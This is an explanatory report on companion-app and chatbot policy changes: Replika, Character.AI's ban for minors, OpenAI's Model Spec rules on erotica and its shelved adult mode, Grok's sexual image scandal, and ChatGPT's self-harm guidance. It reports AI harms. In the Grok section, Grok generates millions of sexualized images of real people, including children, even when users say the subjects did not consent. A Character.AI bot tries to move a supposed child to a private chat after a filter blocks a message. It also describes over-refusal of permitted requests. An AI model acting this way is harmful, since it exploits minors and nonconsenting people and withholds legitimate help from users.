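These experiments are good evidence that a colder companion makes people expect to mourn more. They are weaker evidence for the researchers' explanation that users believe the original companion has gone. People who held that belief more strongly reported more mourning and valued the app less, but the experiment did not control what they believed, and being upset may also make someone readier to say that the companion is no longer the same. Participants also imagined a scenario about coldness in general, so the results do not measure how much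 harm Replika's update did.

### Distress after changes to other companions

Changes like Replika's have since become common. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 changes that companies made to 19 companion apps and general chatbots between February 2023 and May 2026. Half were for safety or regulatory reasons. In 20 cases the company gave inadequate notice, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to save conversations, a refund or temporary access to the old model. All five changes that narrowed what users could discuss or roleplay came without adequate notice.

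For 19 of these events, the researchers analyzed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. They compared these with posts in forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for whatever else was happening at the time. After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose about 10%, stress 6% and suicidal thoughts 11.5%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before an event, for example, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%.

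That is a modest effect for a whole forum, though it could be serious for the few people whose posts account for it. The effect is also uncertain, because the plausible range for suicidal expression included no increase and the researchers relied on classifiers that were about 90% accurate in earlier tests. A constant error rate would not by itself produce a sudden rise, but the classifiers might mislabel posts saying a companion has "died" because they resemble the posts about real crises used in training.

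Distress rose more when a company removed something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help. Poor notice had no clear immediate effect, though it was associated with a gradual rise in depressive posts. The study by Do and colleagues covers only 19 events, too few to separate these factors reliably, and most were changes that had already drawn complaints. Still, the results suggest that a warning may do little for people who can't act on it.

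### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI hosts more than 10 million characters, most of them created by users. Its restrictions began with teenagers. In October 2024, the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide after sexual conversations with the site's chatbots, filed a wrongful death lawsuit. That same day, the company introduced measures to stop minors from having such conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reported that more lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers followed. The claims in these lawsuits are allegations, unlike the coroner's conclusions about Molly Russell.

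On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and said it would gradually lower the limit. Teenagers could still read their old chats and make videos and stories with characters (Fortune, 2025). The ban replaced a narrower rule against sexual conversations, which had lasted 13 months, and also ended conversations about homework, loneliness or an imaginary kingdom.

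Character.AI used age prediction, estimating from users' behavior which accounts belonged to minors. Its software considered their conversations and other data, including the type of character they chose, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. The company also used Persona, an outside age-checking service. If these methods were not enough, it could ask for a face scan or government identification, TechBriefly (2025) reported. An adult who likes characters popular with teenagers may therefore have to show identification, and a teenager with adult tastes may go undetected. OpenAI also tries to detect minors, but it moves them to a teen version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*).

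There is little good evidence about whether the ban worked. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the site, calls the site's age enforcement weak and says it is easy to sign up with a false age. It also says young people were still getting in, but its evidence is only anecdotal and rests partly on how many of them share their characters on TikTok. A TikTok video does not show when its maker last used the site or whether the software had identified them as a minor.

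The evidence of distress is mostly personal testimony. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companion apps, quotes one person who wrote that an app had "helped me manage my mental health" but was now closed to them as a minor. Others objected that companies were treating sex as the main reason teenagers used these apps, when many wanted comfort or a creative outlet. They did not ask for unrestricted access, and one proposed sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material, roughly what Character.AI had tried in 2024.

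Nobody seems to have counted how many teenagers moved to other companion apps. *Technically Love* (2026), which sorted Reddit discussions about AI romance by topic, found that people regularly compared apps and talked about switching. But in the posts it quotes, users complain about glitches and poor replies, not the age limit, and those who talked about switching may not have done so.

Character.AI had gone bankrupt by October 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). The ban may have driven users away, but the company also faced lawsuits and competition from general chatbots, so its bankruptcy is poor evidence about the ban's effect.

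### Whether to cut users off at once or gradually

The argument for acting at once is that if a chatbot is having sexual conversations with children, a month's notice means another month of them. Filters may not be enough to stop them. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes an undated test, quoted in Character.AI's bankruptcy case, in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old. After a filter blocked one message in a sexual exchange, the character tried to move the supposed child to a private chat. A teenager in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* reported that a chatbot continued to use sexual language after learning that the user was underage.

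Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) reports on research suggesting that long use may also deepen users' distress. The team included Talayeh Aledavood, who also worked on *Disrupted Companionship*. The two studies are compatible, because a companion can harm someone over time and still be painful to lose. If both are true, delaying a change makes the eventual loss harder. A long transition also gives minors time to set up accounts with false ages.

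The argument for a gradual cutoff is that people cope better with an ending they can prepare for. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who were warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss, especially if they were strongly attached. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that users got no closure when a platform ended or changed their companion, and recommends that companies design proper endings. Human relationships often fade as people move or change schools. Companions have no such natural endpoint, as *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out, so the company has to provide one.

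Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues for parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead of a general cutoff, because blanket bans also cut children off from useful tools. This is persuasive if the safeguards work, but the sexual conversations described above are a reason to doubt that they did at Character.AI.

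Users need time to save conversations, say goodbye and find someone else to talk to. This is a better reason for a gradual cutoff than the comparison to weaning someone off a drug. That comparison is weak because research has not established dependence on AI companions as a clinical disorder, according to *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review.

Companies can end different kinds of conversation at different speeds. Sexual conversations with minors should stop the same day, because the risk is serious and a transition would prolong it. Ordinary conversations with them can wind down over several weeks, as Character.AI's did. Luka had little justification for removing erotic roleplay for adults without notice, since they were not the reason for the Italian order. It could have closed the feature to new accounts first, which is roughly the policy it eventually adopted.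 How long a transition should last is still a guess, because Do and colleagues recorded whether a company offered help, but not how much or for how long.

Some ways of helping users also create risks. Character.AI let teenagers keep reading their old chats, which may have softened the loss, but a bankrupt company could then sell those records. Brinsa reports that one $10 million bid covers both the app and the stored chats, and depends on transferring the chats without asking users for permission again.

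## OpenAI's rule on erotica and the shelved adult mode

Luka removed erotic roleplay that its users already had, whereas OpenAI promised erotica and shelved it before launch. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would produce erotica for adults who verified their age, a feature that became known as adult mode. OpenAI missed two launch dates and in March 2026 put the feature on hold indefinitely.

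Coverage of the episode often conflated the written rule in OpenAI's Model Spec, ChatGPT's actual responses to sexual requests, and the product Altman had promised. OpenAI shelved the product within six months of his promise, while the written rule barely changed and ChatGPT did not consistently follow it.

### From "not safe for work" to "grown-up mode"

The first Model Spec, in May 2024, had a single rule for "not safe for work" content. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes the rule as covering anything unsuitable for "a conversation in a professional setting", which might include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. That is an odd standard for a product many people use at home. TechSpot's *OpenAI considers letting users create AI-generated porn* reports that, in a note under the rule, OpenAI said it was exploring "whether we can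 responsibly provide" such material in age-appropriate contexts.

OpenAI greatly expanded the document in February 2025, to 63 pages. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that OpenAI now wanted models to be less cautious about sensitive topics in general. In the updated note, OpenAI said that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode", and that it was exploring "how to let developers and users generate erotica and gore", whereas in May 2024 it had been exploring whether to allow this. It also ruled out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. A user who quoted the note in the forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?* wished for an update on the initiative, but OpenAI repeated the same words in the version of October 27, 2025.

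By then OpenAI had split up the original rule. The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published that October ranks instructions by authority, from root rules, which nothing can override, down to guidelines, which a model can set aside when the context calls for it. Slurs against protected groups fall under a root rule. The rule against swearing is a guideline, so a model can swear if a user asks it to play a realistic pirate. The rule on erotica and gore is in between, at the system level.

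Only OpenAI can override a system-level rule. A developer who builds a romance-writing app on OpenAI's models cannot unlock explicit scenes, and neither can a user who tells ChatGPT that she is 40. OpenAI can change the rule for a particular product or group of users by adding an instruction that the model receives with the conversation. The Model Spec lists a user's age as one reason to do so.

This level was new. The February version (OpenAI, 2025) had put OpenAI's fixed rules and these added instructions in one category called "platform". The company separated them on September 12, 2025, a month before Altman's promise, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The notes explain the update mainly by saying that models were starting to act as agents, and they do not connect the change with erotica. Still, the separation meant that OpenAI could introduce an adult mode without rewriting its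 rule on erotica, so an unchanged Model Spec is weak evidence about what the company was planning.

### What the October 2025 rule allows

The Model Spec sorts disallowed material into three tiers:

| Tier | What it covers | When the model may produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never, even to translate text that the user supplies |
| Restricted | Detailed instructions for causing harm, private personal data | Only when reworking text that the user supplies |
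| Sensitive | Erotica, extreme gore, depictions of illegal or nonconsensual sex | In suitable scientific, historical, news or artistic contexts, or when reworking text that the user supplies |

The top tier contains nothing else because OpenAI wanted "to maximize freedom for our users". A model must refuse to write about a high-school freshman having sex with a teacher, though it may offer a story that leaves out the sex and deals with the consequences. It may also discuss the subject without graphic detail in sex education, or when someone describes being abused.

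Two worked examples show where OpenAI draws the line for adults. In one, a user asks for a "steamy story" about two people having sex on a train. The model should say that it can't write anything explicit, then write a version full of sexual tension. If TechSpot was right that OpenAI's 2024 rules also prohibited "suggestive" content, OpenAI loosened its rules without needing an adult mode.

In the other example, a user asks in blunt terms what happens during intercourse. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should explain the biology, and the refusal "I can't help with generating erotic content" is a violation.

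Under the exception for reworking text, a novelist can have the model translate an explicit scene between adults or correct its grammar, but can't have it write the scene or fill in a missing paragraph. OpenAI reasons that users who already have the text gain little new ability to do harm, and that content moderators need help classifying such text. This is sensible, but it makes the rule depend on who wrote the words as well as how explicit they are.

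The exception for art is the least clear. A short story is presumably art, but the story about the train must not be explicit, so asking for fiction is evidently not enough. The Model Spec does not explain what would be enough. Its section on reworking text also states that the rules on restricted and sensitive content have no "good cause" exception, even for research that seems legitimate. This is consistent with the exception for scientific contexts if material in a suitable context was never disallowed, but a model has to infer that from passages that seem to conflict. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether refusing a literary sex scene was an error.

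### The October 2026 rewrite

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

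OpenAI probably kept its rule on erotica when it updated its Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in practice. The ranking of instructions was fundamentally the same, and the "red lines", which include a ban on using the models to create child abuse images, had not changed. Mowshowitz was looking for important changes and would probably have noted one as conspicuous as permission for erotica.

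The same comparison is weaker evidence about the "grown-up mode" note. The note is commentary for human readers, and removing it would not change how the model should behave, so a reviewer could easily overlook it. OpenAI also had a reason to remove the note, since it had shelved the product seven months earlier.

The Model Spec alone would not settle the matter. The note offered erotica only "so long as our usage policies are met", and those policies are a separate document, with a new version in force since November 20, 2026.

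Because OpenAI writes explicit rules with examples, outsiders can at least trace such changes. Anthropic's equivalent document, the constitution for its Claude models, emphasizes character and virtue more, and Mowshowitz thought the difference between the two companies' approaches had, if anything, grown. A model that uses judgment may handle an unusual request better than one that follows a rule. But if a developer relies on the model's judgment for sexual content, outsiders will find it harder to tell when the developer has changed its policy.

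### What ChatGPT did when asked

ChatGPT was sometimes stricter and sometimes more permissive than the written rule. *OpenAI's NSFW policy*, a forum post, said people had been "sexting with ChatGPT" and ignoring the app's warnings. If so, the model was complying while another part of the product flagged the conversation, which can happen when a separate classifier checks it. The post welcomed the idea of a grown-up mode but argued that it should still have limits, because it was easy to overstep one's own boundaries with a model that had none.

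Other users often ran into moderation even when telling stories, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman promises 'new version of ChatGPT' that behaves more like GPT‑4o*. These anecdotes cannot show whether ChatGPT more often blocked permitted content or allowed prohibited content, and a refused story may have been explicit enough to break the rule.

The title of another forum post, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, shows how easily people confused OpenAI's written rule with Altman's promise. Altman had said a future product would allow explicit content, but the rule still prohibited it. When the poster asked ChatGPT about the December launch, ChatGPT replied that it would "never" allow explicit content. That answer was poor evidence, because a model has no special knowledge of its developer's plans. It can describe the rules it learned in training, or make something up.

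OpenAI acknowledged in both October 2025 and October 2026 that its models did not fully reflect the Model Spec. Its March 2026 tests for such gaps are more informative than asking a model what it is allowed to do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests as covering risky situations and sensitive topics, among much else.

### Altman's promise and the two delays

Altman made the promise in a post on X on October 14, 2025. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of concerns about mental health, and conceded that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many people who had no such problems. OpenAI would allow erotica in December, when it expected to have its age checks more fully in place. heise online's *Adult Mode* described this as backtracking, since OpenAI had only recently tightened ChatGPT's safeguards and its protections for young people.

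The announcement, which TechRadar called a "policy reversal", did not change OpenAI's written policy. Thirteen days later, OpenAI published a new Model Spec that still prohibited erotica and still said the company was "exploring" a grown-up mode. The Model Spec can be up to three months ahead of the models, so it could have included a feature due in December. OpenAI may have planned to permit erotica through a system-level instruction and seen no need to change the text, or Altman may have announced the decision before the company had finished making it.

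The same update added a root rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the model, even when a user sees it as a companion. Root rules outrank system-level ones, so an adult mode could have allowed ChatGPT to write an explicit scene but not to behave like a possessive partner. That would have been a large restriction for someone hoping to replace Replika.

On December 11, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told reporters that she expected adult mode in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI was still in the early stages of testing age prediction and wanted to improve it first, according to Peters (2025), in *ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026*. Grok and other chatbots already offered sexual material, so waiting gave OpenAI's competitors a longer head start. A week later, OpenAI published new rules for teenage users that required the model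 to refuse sexualized roleplay with them.

In March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode again, saying that other improvements had higher priority and that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. Later that month it put the feature on hold with no new date. OpenAI's notes on its models record no launch between then and August 2026. Their summary of the August Model Spec update mentions teenagers' relationships with the chatbot but not erotica for adults.

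OpenAI dropped its plan to allow erotica about five months after announcing it, and OnlyFans had earlier dropped its planned ban on sexually explicit content after six days. In both cases, the existing rule for users stayed in place.

### Why OpenAI shelved it

OpenAI itself gave two reasons for the delays, age prediction and other priorities. News reports added objections from advisers, staff and investors.

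Age prediction is a convincing reason for the first delay. Simo named it publicly, and it was a specific technical problem that OpenAI could expect to solve. It is less convincing as the whole reason for an indefinite hold, because OpenAI went on to develop a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which also depends on telling teenagers from adults. However, a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult ordinarily gets the standard ChatGPT, but could get erotica if adult mode were available. Age prediction might therefore be accurate enough for the teen version but not for adult mode.

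"Other priorities" is probably true but explains little. OpenAI released or updated models four times in March 2026, so its staff were busy. But OpenAI chose those priorities, and in October this feature had been important enough for the chief executive to announce it with a date.

Objections from advisers, staff and investors would better explain why OpenAI stopped setting dates, since a better classifier would not satisfy someone who thinks the company should not sell erotica at all. It is hard to tell how much each group mattered, because people who opposed a project have more reason to talk to reporters than people who were content to drop it, and a company may hear objections for months before some other problem makes it act on them. One stated aim of the Model Spec is to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm", and a product that might expose children to sexual content obviously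 risks both.

Most likely, weak age checks caused the first delay, and the delay gave the project's opponents time to prevail. Neither of OpenAI's public explanations mentioned app stores or card companies, which heavily influenced Tumblr and itch.io. These companies may have influenced OpenAI's decision privately, but the public evidence can be explained without them.

OpenAI also had a practical reason to stop before launch. Replika's users mourned the loss of a feature they had built relationships around, while people waiting for adult mode lost only something they had looked forward to. If OpenAI doubted it could keep the feature, shelving it in March was much kinder than launching it and removing it a year later.

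### How many people age prediction would misplace

Age verification requires proof of age, such as an identity document, while age prediction only estimates age from behavior. Altman had promised erotica to adults who verified their age, and if all of them had to show a document, prediction errors would matter much less. OpenAI waited for better prediction, which suggests that it meant to rely on prediction for at least some users. This would let adults read erotica without handing over identification, which many would not want to provide.

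Software that predicts age can mistake a teenager for an adult or an adult for a teenager. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 100,000 of which belong to teenagers, and its software is wrong about 5% of each group. It would treat 5,000 teenagers as adults and 45,000 adults as teenagers. Almost a third of the accounts it labeled as teenagers' would belong to adults, because the service has far more adults than teenagers. An accurate classifier wrongly removes many harmless photographs for the same reason, since most photographs are harmless.

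The company can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. The software produces something like a probability that an account belongs to a minor, and the company decides how high it must be before the account gets the teen version. The error rates below are invented to show the tradeoff and are not OpenAI's:

| Setting | Teenagers missed | Adults misjudged | Teenagers treated as adults | Adults treated as teenagers |
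|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 15% | 1% | 15,000 | 9,000 |
| Middle | 5% | 5% | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| Strict | 1% | 15% | 1,000 | 135,000 |

OpenAI describes its models as serving hundreds of millions of people. At that scale, even a very good system would misclassify many teenagers and many adults. With 500 million accounts and the same share of teenagers, the strict setting would still treat 500,000 teenagers as adults and 67.5 million adults as teenagers.

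Mistakenly putting an adult in the teen version is easier to correct than putting a teenager in the adult version. The adult will notice the restrictions and can prove their age, though this means giving up some privacy. A teenager in the adult version has no reason to complain, so the company may never learn of the error. This is a good argument for combining a strict setting with an easy way for adults to appeal.

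An average error rate may also understate the problem for adult mode. Teenagers who want to use it have a reason to lie about their age or imitate an adult, so software that misses 1% of all teenagers could miss a much higher share of this group. OpenAI could reduce this risk by predicting users' age for ordinary conversations and requiring proof of age for erotica, which is closer to what Altman originally promised.

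## Grok's sexual images and the restrictions of 2026

OpenAI shelved its adult mode before release, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released sexual features and restricted them after a scandal. Its chatbot, Grok, has its own website and app and replies to posts on Musk's social network, X (formerly Twitter). At the end of December 2025, it became common for X users to have Grok turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images. X and xAI tightened the rules twice in the next 16 days.

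### X's consent rule and Grok's "spicy" setting

X formally allowed pornography in May 2024. According to the Manila Bulletin, this made official what Twitter had already permitted before Musk bought it in 2022. An internal company presentation cited by Quartz had put adult content at 13% of posts.

X's policy allowed sexual material "as long as it is consensually produced and distributed" and prohibited nonconsensual material and the sexualization of minors (quoted in Deseret News, 2024). Users had to put adult posts behind a content warning. The policy also covered AI-generated and animated material (Chain Store Age, *X allows adult content*). It therefore allowed an AI-generated picture of an imaginary couple having sex, but not a fake nude of a real woman who had not agreed to it.

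In 2025 xAI gave Grok's image and video generator a "spicy" setting for sexual material. The results can comply with X's policy if the people shown are invented or have consented, but the software can't reliably check this. By May 2025 there were already reports of users getting Grok to undress women in photographs, so xAI had more than seven months' warning before the restrictions of 2026.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents that supposedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter of that year. Vergnolle argues that xAI chose to go without the missing safeguards for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The early reports and the small team support this, although they don't establish that anyone at xAI foresaw how many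 images users would make or that the victims would include children.

### How many images Grok produced

On December 29, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. Users could make a request in a public reply, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that making and publishing a fake sexual image had previously required separate tools and steps, but on X a user could now do both with a single public request.

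The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. Using AI-assisted analysis, it classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about 3 million sexualized images in all, which Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* calculates as 190 a minute.

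The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. The newspaper based this estimate on 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7. It used one AI model to pick out images containing women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

heise online's *Analyses* combined the two estimates into a range of 1.8 to 3 million. They are closer than that suggests, because the periods differ. The Times estimate works out at 200,000 images a day and CCDH's at about 273,000, and CCDH also counted men and children. The two organizations may have drawn the line for "sexualized" in different places as well.

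With a sample of 20,000, the sampling error on CCDH's 65% is less than one percentage point. Its estimate for children is much less precise because it is based on only 101 images. Scaled up, these give a total of about 23,000, with a plausible range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. That range doesn't account for errors by the software or in judging age, so Vergnolle's "at least 23,000" is too firm. Some of the images CCDH classed as sexualized also may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Still, even the bottom of the range is more than 1,700 images of children a day.

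CCDH did not assess whether the people in the images had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some adults may have altered pictures of themselves, so the 3 million figure is not a count of non-consensual images.

### What xAI restricted, and for whom

X first put the responsibility on users. It said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That would be a reasonable answer if users had tricked a well-guarded model, but Grok had produced these images by the million. Restrictions on the product followed in three steps:

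| Date in 2026 | What changed | Whom it covered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Grok's account on X stopped posting images on request | X users who did not pay | Paying users, X's "Edit image" button, and Grok's own site and app |
| January 14 | X barred the use of Grok to put real people in revealing clothing, and blocked the feature where it was illegal | All X users | Grok's own site and app |
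| March 19 | xAI closed Grok's image generator on its own site and app to free users | Users of the site and app who did not pay | Paying subscribers |

Only the January 14 restriction was a rule about content; the other two limited who could make images. Requiring payment makes users easier to trace and presumably reduces their number, but it doesn't protect the person in the photograph. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit in which Lefkowitz argued that the paid tier made money from the feature without dealing with the underlying risk.

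X's written policy had required consent all along, but X and xAI had let Grok produce images that the policy prohibited. They reversed that practice. The new rule was also stricter than the written policy, because it covered real people even if they had consented.

### What testers found after January

The January 14 rule had gaps. Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app still undressed real people in images, and in late January CBS News found that verified X users could still make such images. Reuters found that Grok produced sexualized images even when users told it that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This is a more serious failure than missing a disguised request, because users had stated the fact that should have led Grok to refuse.

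The best measurement comes from Fontana and colleagues, who collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok on X between February 19 and March 27. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images in 50,041. An open-weight model flagged 2,643 of these as conversations in which a user had asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had supplied one. A human annotator checked every flag and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041.

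The human check was essential because 42% of the software's flags were wrong, even though it mislabeled only about 2% of the harmless conversations. The software probably missed few real cases, since it caught about 98% in a test on 200 conversations that three people had labeled. The 1,436 conversations with missing images are another source of error, because X may have deleted some of those images for breaking its rules. Even if all the missing images had been sexualized images of real people, the share would have been less than 6%.

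CCDH's 65% and this 3% are not directly comparable because CCDH classified single images by how they looked, while Fontana and colleagues classified whole conversations and required an explicit request. But the difference is so large that the restrictions very probably greatly reduced the number of these images on X. The researchers found the remaining cases throughout the five weeks, not just on one day.

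About 81% of the people in the images appeared to be women or girls. The model classified about 23% as private individuals, though it matched the human labels for people's public roles only 52% of the time.

The nine most active of the 839 accounts in the sample were responsible for a fifth of the 1,526 cases. X had threatened to suspend people who used Grok this way. Suspending those nine accounts early might have prevented up to 300 of the cases.

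The study covers only public posts on X, not images people made privately on Grok's site or app. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Users may have made some of them before the restrictions, in which case xAI failed to remove existing images rather than to block new ones. Clubic also reported that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents.

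### Blocks, investigations and lawsuits

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 for about three weeks, Malaysia on January 11 for 12 days, and the Philippines on January 16 for five days. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X or xAI had added safeguards or promised to. All three countries had restored access by February 1, and Grok was still producing these images in the sample that Fontana and colleagues collected, which begins on February 19.

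The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks may have contributed to the January 14 rule, but so may other events that week. On January 9, Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, was asked about banning X and said all options were on the table. Ofcom, the UK regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general announced one on January 14. On January 15, Ofcom called X's changes a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

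Ofcom (2026) explained in February that Britain's Online Safety Act applies to chatbot images that users share with one another or find through search, but generally not to images that a chatbot makes for one person. Ofcom could therefore investigate X but not the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service, where xAI's own restrictions were weakest. A separate law made it a crime from February 6 to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. That law applies to users as well, regardless of where the image was made.

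Ofcom tested Grok on X in February and March using its own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. On October 14 it narrowed its investigation to illegal content and to how X handles reports and complaints. It had not yet issued even a provisional decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. It had not reached a decision by December 3. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". If the Commission accepts Vergnolle's argument that Grok is part of X or a related system, X should have assessed Grok's risks before the scandal. The EU's €120 million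 fine against X in December 2025 was for other violations. The EU accepted X's proposed remedies for those violations in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

Lawmakers moved faster than the Commission. *Criar nudez falsa com IA já é ilegal na Europa* (Simões, 2026) reported that an EU ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect at the start of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced the old one. But the new ban has the advantage that a regulator can apply it directly to a tool without first proving that a platform assessed its risks badly.

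French police searched X's Paris offices in February, and Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok images by March, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that the deepfakes had violated Canadian privacy law, before Ofcom or the Commission reached a conclusion (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*).

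In the United States, 35 state attorneys general called on xAI in January to stop allowing sexual deepfakes. The city of Baltimore and three teenagers from Tennessee sued the company in March. An amended complaint cited by Vergnolle alleges that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails".

Three US senators also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Grok still has apps for iPhones and Android phones. Tumblr's later owner suspected that Apple considered Twitter too big to block, and Grok's continued availability is consistent with that, though X's quick restrictions may also have given Apple a reason to wait.

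### What happened to lawful adult material

Almost none of this pressure concerned consensual adult fiction, such as an explicit picture of two invented adults. In its February statement, Ofcom said that a chatbot may generate pornography in Britain if it checks that users are adults, but that sharing an intimate image of a real person without consent is a crime. The EU's new ban also depends on consent. In the campaign against itch.io, by contrast, payment companies objected to fictional games.

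X's policy still allows consensual adult content, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes pornography on X as restricted by age, not prohibited. Nobody seems to have measured whether Grok's new filters also block lawful fiction. They probably block some, because they have to classify whether a realistic face belongs to an actual person, and even the researchers labeling images for Fontana and colleagues sometimes disagreed about that.

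The January rule prohibits some harmless images of real people, such as an adult's edit of their own holiday photograph. In 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, or about 4%, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. X can't easily verify such claims, and an exception would encourage false ones. Civitai made a similar tradeoff when it banned all images of real people. Because so few requests were of this kind, the rule seems justified.

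Other changes affected lawful material more broadly. When xAI put its image generator behind a paywall in March, free users could no longer generate any images, including landscapes and cartoons. Ofcom also found that some unverified accounts could get around X's age checks, a flaw it said was not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed the flaw, so children in Britain, and adults there who don't want to prove their age, can no longer access pornography on X.

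## ChatGPT's changing rules on suicide and self-harm

xAI restricted Grok mainly by having it refuse requests and by limiting who could make them. Refusal is a much less adequate answer when someone tells a chatbot that they want to die. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to withhold self-harm instructions since early 2023 and has kept that rule. What it expects from the rest of the reply has changed several times, mostly since August 2025, when a family sued the company over their son's death.

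### What the Model Spec asks for

The basic approach is older than the Model Spec, which first appeared in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company was already training its models in 2023 to decline requests for self-harm instructions, acknowledge users' feelings and steer them toward help. By February 2025 the Model Spec had separate sections on not encouraging self-harm and on supporting users in discussions of mental health, according to the list of headings in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

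In the October 2025 version, OpenAI made the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm a root rule, while the guidance on supportive conversation was only a default. A user who finds the sympathetic language grating can ask ChatGPT to drop it, but neither users nor developers can authorize ChatGPT to enable self-harm.

Under that version, the model should also notice indirect signs of danger, such as a user's remark that everyone would be better off without them. In one example, someone who has lost their job and can't pay rent asks where to buy an ordinary item that is also a possible means of suicide. The model should express concern and offer crisis contacts. Naming shops is a violation, even if the model expresses sympathy first. Some people who ask such a question won't be suicidal, but OpenAI accepts withholding the information from them too when the context "strongly suggests a credible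 risk".

The self-harm section now also covers delusions and mania. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called this "new guidance" in a post quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, while OpenAI described the changes in its announcement as making longstanding goals more explicit. The distinction matters little to users, because people outside OpenAI can't easily check a goal that isn't in the text.

OpenAI also made a smaller edit that affected harmful requests in general. In April 2025 it wrote that some categories of request required "refusal or extra caution", and by October it had changed this to "refusal or safe completion". Safe completion is a training method that teaches a model to give as much help as it safely can, even if that is only a partial or general answer. For self-harm, this means the model withholds the instructions but keeps talking with the user about what is wrong.

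The October 2026 rewrite probably left this guidance much as it was, since Mowshowitz found the old and new texts similar in practice.

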